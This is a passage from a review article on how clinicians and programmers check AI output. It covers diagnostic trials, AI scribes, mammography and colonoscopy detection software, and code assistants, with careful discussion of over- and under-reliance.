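Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points. These averages cover all six vignettes, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the errors lowered scores only in those three, the loss there was about 28 points.

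Both groups had advice, so the trial measures the effect of flawed advice relative to good advice. It does not show that physicians would have done better without ChatGPT. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another randomised trial in Pakistan, included a group without a language model. Those physicians averaged 42.6%, against 71.4% for colleagues who could use one. The two trials recruited different people and may have used different vignettes, so their scores are not strictly comparable. Still, physicians in the first trial who were given errors in half their cases scored 73.3%, which does not suggest that flawed advice left them worse off than no advice.

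However, consistently wrong advice can be worse than none. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues measured clinicians' accuracy without help and then with predictions from an AI model that was not a chatbot. Accuracy started at 73.0%, according to McKnight's Senior Living. It rose by 2.9 points with a standard model and fell by 11.3 points with a systematically biased one. Explaining the biased predictions recovered only about two points, which was not a significant improvement.

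The errors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues were also far more frequent than the rare failures that concern complacency researchers. If a tool gave similarly damaging advice in one case in 20, and physicians noticed the same share of errors, the average loss would be 1.4 points instead of 14. They might well notice a smaller share, because a physician whose chatbot has been right for weeks has less reason to distrust it than a participant who has just spotted one bad recommendation among six. The trial therefore probably overstates the average loss from errors in practice, but may understate how often physicians would accept a given error.

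The trial shows that a 20-hour course in AI is not enough to make physicians reliable checkers. The training may still have helped, because every participant had received it and untrained physicians might have accepted more of the errors.

### When physicians change their answers

Another way to study reliance is to record what physicians think before they see the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with CORA, a dermatology system they built. CORA searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, then gives an answer with the passages it cites.

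Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions. For each question, they first chose an answer unaided. They then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, and rated whether each passage supported that answer. Finally, they could keep or change their own answer. The invitation had not told them that CORA would sometimes be wrong.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and overturned 23 right ones. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply the full breakdown below.

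| First answers | Decisions | Physician right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right, CORA right | 473 | 467 |
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 | 110 |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |

Chanda and colleagues used two measures of reliance. Relative AI reliance is how often physicians switched to CORA's answer when they were initially wrong and CORA was right (110 of 171 decisions, or 64.3%). Relative self-reliance is how often physicians kept their answer when they were initially right and CORA was wrong (31 of 48 decisions, or 64.6%). Ideally, both would be 100%. A physician who always deferred to CORA would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse.

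CORA was wrong in 92 decisions. The physicians had the right answer in 48 of these (52%) before they saw its advice and in 31 (34%) afterwards. Relative self-reliance leaves out the other 44 decisions, in which the physician did not have the right answer to begin with, so it is not quite a catch rate.

Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians were selective about when to defer, since blind deference would have pushed relative self-reliance towards zero. This standard is lenient, because the physicians met it despite giving up a right answer about a third of the time when CORA contradicted it. But deferring was often reasonable. In the 219 decisions where only the physician or only CORA was right, CORA was right 171 times. A physician who accepted every answer from CORA would have scored 87.5%, higher than the 82.6% that the physicians achieved by using their own judgement.

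On these questions, under-reliance was more common than over-reliance. In 61 cases, physicians rejected correct advice that would have fixed their answer, and in at most 17 they gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one. This fits the argument for autonomous AI made in *JAMA*, but the counts do not measure how serious each error was.

Seeing CORA's advice raised physicians' accuracy by about 16 points where the advice was right and lowered it by about 18 points where it was wrong. At those rates, the gains and losses would roughly cancel out if CORA were wrong in a little under half of all cases, and a tool that was wrong more often would do net harm. That is close to the share of flawed vignettes that Qazi and colleagues gave their treatment group. However, physicians would presumably come to trust such a poor tool less.

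### How a citation can mislead

Physicians resisted bad advice more often when they judged that the cited passages did not support it. They kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) when they judged that no passage supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they judged that at least one did. They were also more likely to adopt CORA's correct answers when those seemed well supported (93 of 121, or 77%) than when they did not (17 of 50, or 34%).

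The physicians were sensible to pay attention to the citations. When most of the physicians who rated a question found a supporting passage, CORA's answer was correct 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they found none. But a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verified.

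The groups of 23 and 25 decisions are too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the 35% figure runs from 17% to 53%. Several physicians answered many of the same questions, so one especially misleading passage could account for more than one of the 15 abandoned answers. The intervals allow for differences between physicians but not for this overlap in questions.

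It is also unclear whether the citations caused the physicians to change their minds, because the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more willing both to see support in a passage and to give up their original answer. An experiment that paired the same wrong answers with different passages, or with none, could distinguish between these explanations.

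In some ways, the study made checking easier than it would be in a clinic. Participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, and Columbia DBMI reported that physicians defer more when they see the AI's answer before forming their own. Participants also had to rate every passage before moving on, with the relevant sentences already highlighted by software, whereas a busy physician may not open a citation at all. But participants were not supposed to consult colleagues or look anything up, as a physician with doubts could do.

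The questions also favoured CORA. The researchers used only those for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient, fewer than half of the original pool. CORA would probably be wrong more often on questions that physicians choose themselves.

### Good advice that physicians do not use

An earlier trial suggested that physicians can fail to benefit from a good tool. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult vignettes. All of them could use conventional resources, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. The adjusted difference of two points had a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial could not rule out a modest benefit or a small loss.

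GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. In the statistical comparison, it scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who used it evidently did not get its full benefit, and one possible reason is that they rejected correct suggestions. But they also had to write their own prompts, whereas the researchers gave the model a carefully developed prompt along with the case, and Goh and colleagues suggest that this may explain the gap. The model's score also rests on only three runs through the cases, and the interval around the 16-point difference is wide, from 2 to 30 points.

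Later trials of assistance have been more encouraging, but physicians with a model still tend not to do better than the model alone. In the trial in Pakistan, access to a model raised physicians' scores from 42.6% to 71.4%, but the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than that. The gain from access was much larger than in the American trial, perhaps partly because the unaided physicians scored much lower. All the participants had received AI training, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain was due to the training.

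*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises several other results. In a second trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that physicians improved whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. Two systematic reviews from the same year found that assisted clinicians do better on average. They also found wide variation between studies and a substantial risk of publication bias, meaning that unfavourable results may be missing.

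Whether assistance helps also depends on how much the physician already knows. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's list of possible diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not that of specialists. The improvement was markedly smaller when the model's output was biased. Less experienced physicians have the most to learn from a correct answer, but they presumably also lack some of the knowledge needed to recognise a wrong one.

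### Advice during real consultations

Studies in working clinics are a better test than vignettes, in which someone has already selected the relevant facts. During a consultation, the physician is still asking questions, and a model can only use what the physician has thought to record. However, it is harder in these studies to establish which advice was wrong.

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult in which a language model checks the clinician's work, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, see the patient and fill in the record. The model reads the record as they work and gives advice, including a red alert for anything it classifies as wrong or harmful. The clinical officer then decides whether to accept the correction.

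*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI tool over 39,849 visits. Those with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The gains depended on a campaign to encourage clinicians to use the tool. Korom works for Penda Health, which has an interest in a good result.

Ranji cited a randomised trial in the same clinics to argue against inferring better outcomes from better records. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analysed the results of 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate slightly favoured the AI,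 but it was not statistically significant.

The trial also provides rare evidence of how clinicians respond to advice during routine work. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised a red alert. It rated 92% of the model's outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28.4%.

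Most of the unjustified responses were probably under-reliance, since most of the advice was sound and clinicians seldom followed it fully. Clinicians may find an alert less welcome than an answer they asked for, because the alert is about a mistake they have made. The 42 unsafe or inappropriate outputs are too few for a firm estimate of how often clinicians accept bad advice.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at whether clinicians pick the right advice. In two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined real patients and wrote care plans, which they could revise after receiving comments from a language model. A physician then assessed each patient independently, treated them, and later judged both versions of the health worker's plan without being told which was which. The health workers' plans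 never affected anyone's care.

The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. They picked recommendations that brought their plan closer to the physician's only slightly more often than if they had chosen at random. As a result, the physicians saw little overall improvement. The revised plans were 2.5 percentage points less likely to omit a needed medication, but they included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

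Laboratory results were similarly mixed. With the model's advice, the health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more such tests for urinary tract infection and anaemia. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

The health workers' own impressions were a poor guide to the quality of the model's advice. They said the model had helped them give better care in 95% of encounters and reported an error in 0.5%. But in a survey at the end of their time in the study, more than half agreed that it sometimes made errors. To report an error during the study, they had to write an explanation, which may have discouraged them from reporting.

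This is the strongest evidence here against selective reliance, but it applies to people working beyond their usual role. The health workers had a three-year diploma and said that outside the study they would have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. Dermatologists answering dermatology questions were better at telling good advice from bad. Agreement with the physician is an imperfect standard for good advice. When more highly trained academic physicians reviewed the written records of 59 selected patients, they clearly preferred the plans revised with AI, apparently because they expected more benefit from the extra treatment the model recommended for high blood pressure.

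### Notes written by AI

Many clinicians now use an ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the medical record. The clinician reviews, corrects and signs the draft. A note mostly records what the clinician has just seen and heard, so checking it should require less expertise than checking a diagnosis.

Some errors are hard to miss. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes two that a clinic found in its AI scribe's Dutch-language notes. The scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, or plant care. It also added advice to continue chemotherapy to a cardiologist's note after the patient had talked about cancer treatment. Because the clinic caught these errors, they are little evidence about the ones it may have missed.

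A missing symptom is harder to notice than an incorrect one because nothing on the page looks wrong. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care, all of which left out some content. *For the record*, a review of the field, points out that the clinician has to recognise what is absent. A clinician who fails to do so makes an omission error.

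Human review can still remove many mistakes. *For the record* cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes produced by speech recognition. But speech recognition tends to produce garbled words, which are easier to notice than a fact missing from a fluent summary. Reviewing also reduces the time that the scribe saves. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft.

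Clinicians edited most AI-drafted notes before signing them, according to *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, and made the most changes in the section that contains the diagnosis and the plan. Some used the AI scribe only for the parts of the note where they considered it reliable. Those with more complex cases, or more legal and billing scrutiny, reported spending more effort on corrections. This behavior is consistent with choosing what to check according to the stakes. Similarly, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots edited nearly all AI-drafted replies to patients before sending them.

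The amount of editing doesn't measure how many errors a physician catches, because a physician may rewrite three sentences for style and leave a wrong dose in the fourth. To find out how many errors remain, someone has to compare the signed note with a recording of the consultation.

Several safety assessments instead rely on clinicians to find errors in their own notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months and rated 356 of them for errors and possible harm. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also used self-audits, in which clinicians found that invented details and omissions were infrequent. Self-audits can identify mistakes that scribes make, but they can't measure what share of those mistakes clinicians catch, because they include only the errors clinicians notice.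 If a draft contains ten errors and the clinician notices seven, the audit will list those seven and omit the other three.

### Vigilance over months

Physicians accept some wrong answers that they could have rejected, including answers to questions they had already got right. The vignette studies were too short to show whether physicians accept more wrong answers as they get used to a tool, which is the question that matters for complacency. Qazi and colleagues gave each physician six cases, and the session with CORA lasted 20 to 30 minutes.

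CORA and the more reliable automation in the gauge experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues both happened to be right in 87.5% of cases. But the people watching the gauges saw nearly 200 faults over two hours, while each physician saw about two wrong answers from CORA. The physicians also never learned whether its advice had been correct, so they saw no run of successes that could have made them careless.

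Vignettes may also overstate how well physicians catch errors because a physician in a study has only the case on the screen to attend to. People monitored the gauges well when they had nothing else to do. In a clinic, other patients are waiting and nobody is grading the physician's answer. But physicians might be more careful with real patients, and if they doubt a chatbot, they can examine the patient again or order a test. It is unknown whether physicians catch more or fewer errors in a clinic than in vignette studies.

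The studies in working clinics lasted longer but were not designed to measure a decline either. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled patients for less than three months. In Nigeria, each health worker saw 25 to 40 patients.

Measuring a decline in how often clinicians catch a model's errors is difficult because good tools make few errors. If a physician consults a model 20 times a day and it is seriously wrong once in 100 cases, the physician will see about one such error in a five-day week. Estimating a catch rate to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 errors, or nearly two years of that physician's work. Fifty physicians would see 100 errors in two weeks, but an independent reviewer would have to find all of them among 10,000 answers. The reviewer would then have to repeat the process months later to see whether the catch rate had changed.

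It would be much easier to measure whether clinicians catch errors if researchers planted the errors themselves, because they would know where to look, but planting wrong advice in a patient's real care is hard to justify. The design used in Nigeria partly avoids this problem. If a second clinician provides the treatment, researchers can plant errors in the model's advice to the first clinician without endangering anyone. But clinicians may take less care over a plan that no patient will receive.

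## Whether image-reading software makes clinicians look less carefully

Omission errors are as much of a risk as commission errors with software that reads medical images, because a clinician may assume an unmarked image is normal. Much of the evidence comes from breast screening, where a radiologist may read more than 5,000 mammograms (breast X-rays) a year, nearly all of them normal.

### Where the software enters the reading

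In the simplest arrangement, the software's marks are visible from the start. The clinician can go straight to the suspicious areas, but may search the rest of the image less thoroughly and miss an unmarked cancer. A mark on healthy tissue can lead to a commission error, in which the clinician orders tests the patient does not need.

The reader can also search the image unaided and turn the marks on afterwards. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, note that this lets radiologists complete their usual systematic search before they see the software's findings. This order should prevent some omission errors, but a reader who knows that marks are coming may rush the first search, or may dismiss a doubtful finding when no mark appears on it. False marks can still lead to commission errors.

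Software can also sort images before anyone reads them. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, but with sorting they can send those with a low risk score to only one. This again risks an omission error, because if the software underrates a cancer, there is no second radiologist to find it and the only reader may be expecting a normal image.

In a fourth arrangement, radiologists read the images without seeing the software's findings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes this arrangement in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had selected it. Radiologists cannot rely on marks they have not seen, so any automation bias can arise only in the discussion.

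### What older mammography software did to its readers

Mammography software was in use long before today's AI systems. One early product, the R2 ImageChecker, marked around 90% of cancers in an evaluation cited in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004). The software also placed an average of two marks on each woman's images, which would be about 400 marks for every cancer in a screening programme that finds five cancers per 1,000 women.

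In a British trial of the ImageChecker, 50 professionals each read 180 cases with and without the software. The software made no significant difference to how many cancers they caught or how many healthy women they recalled for further tests. Alberdi and colleagues wanted to know what readers did when the software was wrong, but the trial contained only about 16 cancers that it had not marked correctly, so they assembled a new set of 60 cases with 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed.

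Twenty readers from the trial examined the new set with the software's marks and recalled 52% of the cancers. To check whether the cases were simply hard, Alberdi and colleagues had 19 other readers examine them without the marks. Those readers recalled 68%.

| Cancers in the set | Recalled with the software | Recalled without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
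| 9 with no marks at all | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six, the figures for unmarked cancers were 33% with the software and 54% without it.

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, which weakens the comparison. Readers with the software recalled fewer cancers of every kind, including the ones it had marked correctly, although that difference was not statistically significant. They also recalled slightly fewer healthy women, so they may just have been more reluctant to recall anyone. Such reluctance reduces recalls more for doubtful cancers than for obvious ones, and could explain part of the 25-point gap for unmarked cancers.

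Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways the software could have caused the rest. Readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no marks, which would be complacency. Or they may have found something suspicious and taken the missing mark as reassurance that it was harmless, which would be automation bias. The software was meant only to direct attention, not to judge what a reader had already found. The study did not record where readers looked, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

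It was also fairly reasonable for readers to treat the absence of marks as a sign that a case was normal. The software marked most normal cases, so an image without marks was good evidence that a woman was healthy. In the earlier trial, each set of 60 cases contained only one or two unmarked cancers. The new set had nine, a third of all its unmarked cases, and nobody told the readers about the change. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the usual share of cancers, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting. A hospital could create the same problem by installing a new version of its software that fails on different cases than the old one did.

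In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalyzed the original trial to see whether its average had masked opposite effects. They measured each reader's ability without the software as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy women wrongly recalled. They rated a cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it unaided.

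With the software, the 44 less able readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval, 0.3 to 2.8), or less than one extra cancer each. The six most able readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers (3.4 to 25.7), or about two fewer cancers each. The software had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 difficult ones.

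The claim that the software harms the best readers is a hypothesis that needs a new trial. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing the pattern in the data. They also selected the six readers for having done best without the software, and people selected for a high score tend to score lower next time, because some of the first score was luck. They doubt that this influenced their results, because readers' ability ratings did not correlate significantly with the share of cancers they caught. But the six had recalled 40% of the difficult cancers unaided, against 29% for the others, so falling back to the others' level would account for 11 points of their 14.5-point drop.

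### Wrong suggestions in later experiments

Some newer systems suggest how to classify an image as well as where to look. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested how radiologists respond when such a suggestion is wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category, on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image is. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

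| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Correct suggestions may have improved accuracy, which would explain some of the gap. A wrong category doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since the categories for a normal image and a harmless finding both lead to routine screening. The suggestions were also probably wrong far more often than they would be in practice, as in the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

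Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, looking for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with AI, compared with 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. This is compatible with the finding by Povyakalo and colleagues, which concerned cancers the software had mostly failed to mark. Less able readers miss most difficult cancers anyway, so a missing mark harms their performance less.

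Neither experiment shows whether readers looked less carefully or looked carefully but deferred to the software. Eye tracking can help distinguish the two. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in the journal *Radiology* in which the median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Readers' eyes settled less often and for less time on these images, so at least part of the problem was a less thorough search. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, describes what may be the same study. Their ten readers worked in Britain's public breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience.

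When the AI is right, its effect on the search varies between studies. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a mammography study by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, radiologists with AI looked longer at the abnormality, covered less of the breast and were more accurate. Matsumoto and colleagues had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes around suspected growths, and again at least two weeks later without them. When a box was correct, the radiologists found the growth 1.3 seconds sooner on average, but they also searched more of the lungs. The session with boxes always came first, so they may have searched more partly because the task was unfamiliar.

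One of these three radiologists followed the boxes in almost 95% of cases. On the 12 X-rays that showed a growth but had no boxes, this radiologist recognised two as abnormal in the session with boxes, compared with eight in the session without them. The other two did slightly better on the same images in the session with boxes. The radiologist who followed the boxes was also the fastest reader in both sessions. With only three participants, the study cannot show how common such readers are, but averaging the results of all three would have hidden the problem.

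Clinicians who change their answer after seeing an AI's output are not always showing automation bias. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their ratings in this way. Their answers were split roughly evenly among several reasons, one of which was that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

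### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest evidence in favour of the software comes from the Swedish Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how radiologists used Transpara, a commercial AI system that gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 9 or lower, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to turn on the AI's marks on the images only at the end of their reading. They were also told to recall any woman whose score was in the top 1%, unless the AI had raised an obvious false alarm.

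The first results covered cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) then reported interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

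| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% less reading. The group's rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not establish a decrease. It did rule out an increase of 20% or more, which was its aim.

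Interval cancers matter most for judging omission errors, because they include cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, so cancers like many of the extra ones probably went undetected in the standard group throughout the follow-up. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer, the type most associated with unnecessary treatment, and 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive.

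The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the AI's highest risk group, despite the instruction to recall them unless the alarm was obviously false. This is good evidence against a strong tendency to commission errors, in which clinicians follow incorrect advice from the software. But it is weak evidence about how carefully they read the mammograms with low scores, and the trial did not track their eye movements.

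The trial provides some evidence about vigilance over time, since women joined it over almost 20 months. The increase in cancers found was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the AI and came to trust it more as follow-up tests confirmed its findings. The difference could be partly chance, but performance shows no sign of the decline that complacency would cause. However, only recalled women had those tests, so radiologists would not have learned from them about cancers that both they and the AI had missed.

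### How biased readers can still find more cancers

The experiments and the trial are compatible because the experiments mostly measure what happens when the software is wrong, while a screening trial counts each kind of case in proportion to how often it occurs.

The harm from less careful reading depends on how many cancers the software misses. If it marks 90 of every 100 cancers, and readers' catch rate for the other ten falls from 46% to 21%, as it did between the two groups studied by Alberdi and colleagues, readers miss two or three more of those ten. If the marks help them find three more of the other 90, that makes up for the loss, and any further gain is a net benefit. But if the software missed two-thirds of the cancers, as in the set that Alberdi and colleagues assembled, the same fall in the catch rate would make readers miss 17 more cancers out of 100, with far fewer marked cancers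 to make up the loss.

For most women in MASAI's AI group, one radiologist read the mammograms with AI, instead of two radiologists reading them. A second radiologist misses cancers too, so the AI only had to help find more cancers than that radiologist would have.

The MASAI researchers wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, an effect Hernström and colleagues call a beneficial bias. A high score should make radiologists less likely to overlook a cancer, and a low score should make them less likely to recall a healthy woman. If the scores are accurate, this influence is not automation bias, and looking somewhat less carefully at low-risk mammograms may be sensible.

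MASAI tested the scores, the marks and their late appearance together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the benefit. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes trials of other arrangements. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each mammogram, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women without a significant change in recalls. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, a result consistent with no difference. The review advises against averaging these results with MASAI's because the trials addressed different questions. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* likewise attributes the benefits of AI to both the product and its place in the screening process.

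Software that improves average results may still cause a reader to miss some cancers they would have found unaided. In their handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi and colleagues say that designers have to balance gains for some patients against harm to others. No screening trial can identify the women who were harmed, because nobody knows what their radiologist would have decided without the software.

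### Endoscopists who switch the software off

The opposite risk is that clinicians ignore useful software. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns about this algorithmic aversion as well as automation bias. False alarms are an obvious reason for aversion, especially during a colonoscopy, where they interrupt the procedure.

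Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists at early, middle and late stages of their careers who had used computer-aided detection (CADe) software to find polyps. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes.

Early-career endoscopists relied on the software most. They described it as extra eyes, reported no difficulty fitting it into their work, and often responded to every alert, including alerts for tiny polyps that might not matter. Relying on the software could help them find more polyps, but Barkun and colleagues note that it may make them less likely to learn to recognise polyps independently. Polish and Japanese colonoscopy studies have examined whether endoscopists who already have that skill lose it.

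Mid-career endoscopists searched on their own and used the software as a backup, consulting its alerts selectively, for example to revisit an area they were unsure about. They generally took a long time to learn which alerts to ignore.

Most late-career endoscopists stopped using the software. They said it distracted them with frequent false alarms and alerts for trivial polyps, and rarely found anything important they had overlooked. Several tried it again every few months to see whether it had improved, and still found it disruptive. Barkun and colleagues cite studies that counted 26 or 27 false alerts per colonoscopy, most of them brief.

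Switching the software off is under-reliance only if it would have found polyps that the endoscopist misses. An expert who already finds nearly all of them may be right to avoid the distraction. But endoscopists cannot easily judge from memory how many polyps the software would have added, because they usually do not learn about those they missed while it was off. Even when it is on, they may think an alert for a polyp they had not yet noticed was unnecessary, since they can easily believe they were about to see it.

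Barkun and colleagues suggest that these habits may explain why CADe raises detection in randomised trials but has more variable effects in everyday practice. The software stays on during trials, whereas doctors in ordinary practice can turn it off. The explanation is plausible, but the interviews did not test it, because the study did not link what endoscopists said about their behaviour to each doctor's adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which at least one adenoma is found.

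The researchers interviewed only 13 deliberately chosen people across three career stages, so the interviews cannot show how many late-career endoscopists switch the software off. Two of the 13, both closely involved in research, did not fit the pattern. Barkun and colleagues call the findings preliminary. They suggest that older doctors may find the software harder to integrate partly because of age-related changes in cognition, but late-career doctors also have the most experience, and 13 interviews cannot separate the effects of age from those of experience.

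## Whether programmers check what the AI produces

Programmers usually have more time to check AI output than endoscopists do, and they check it at three points. They read a suggestion before accepting it, review a finished change, usually a colleague's, before it joins the shared code, and answer the approval prompts that a coding agent shows before it acts. Researchers have more often measured how much people check than how many errors they catch.

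### Reading a suggestion

In the best-known early experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those who could use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model wrote significantly less secure code than those who couldn't, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and phrased their requests more carefully introduced fewer vulnerabilities.

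A second experiment from the same period found much less harm. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a program in C, a language in which memory errors are easy to make. Students with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without one. The tasks were different, so both results could be right. The models used in both experiments are now several generations old, so the results are poor evidence of how secure AI-written code is today. Both experiments also assessed the finished code, not how people had read it. A programmer who accepts a flawed suggestion may have skimmed it or read every line without knowing that it was unsafe.

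*How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (2022) used eye tracking, a more direct measure of reading, to compare people programming with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, and with a human partner. In pair programming, the driver types while the navigator follows along and comments. The study counted fixations, when the eyes rest on one spot. Copilot's code received a mean of 2.10 fixations, about 10 to 12% fewer than the means for drivers (2.38) and navigators (2.33). The paper concludes that programmers direct less visual attention to Copilot's code.

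This difference is small and doesn't necessarily mean carelessness. A navigator watches the code appear character by character and has little else to look at, whereas a Copilot suggestion arrives all at once. Programmers also sometimes use Copilot to complete code they already had in mind, and a glance is enough to see whether the suggestion matches. At other times they use it to find an approach they don't know, which requires much closer reading. A fixation count doesn't distinguish between these uses or measure how many errors the programmer noticed.

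How well people remember their code is another indirect sign of how closely they read it. In *More Code, Less Understanding?* (2026), Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues had 69 students, researchers and professional developers complete one task with any AI tools they liked and another without AI, with up to 75 minutes for each. Participants then answered technical questions, written by an AI model, about the code they had just produced. The median score was 87.5% with AI and 100% without it, a difference of one wrong answer in eight.

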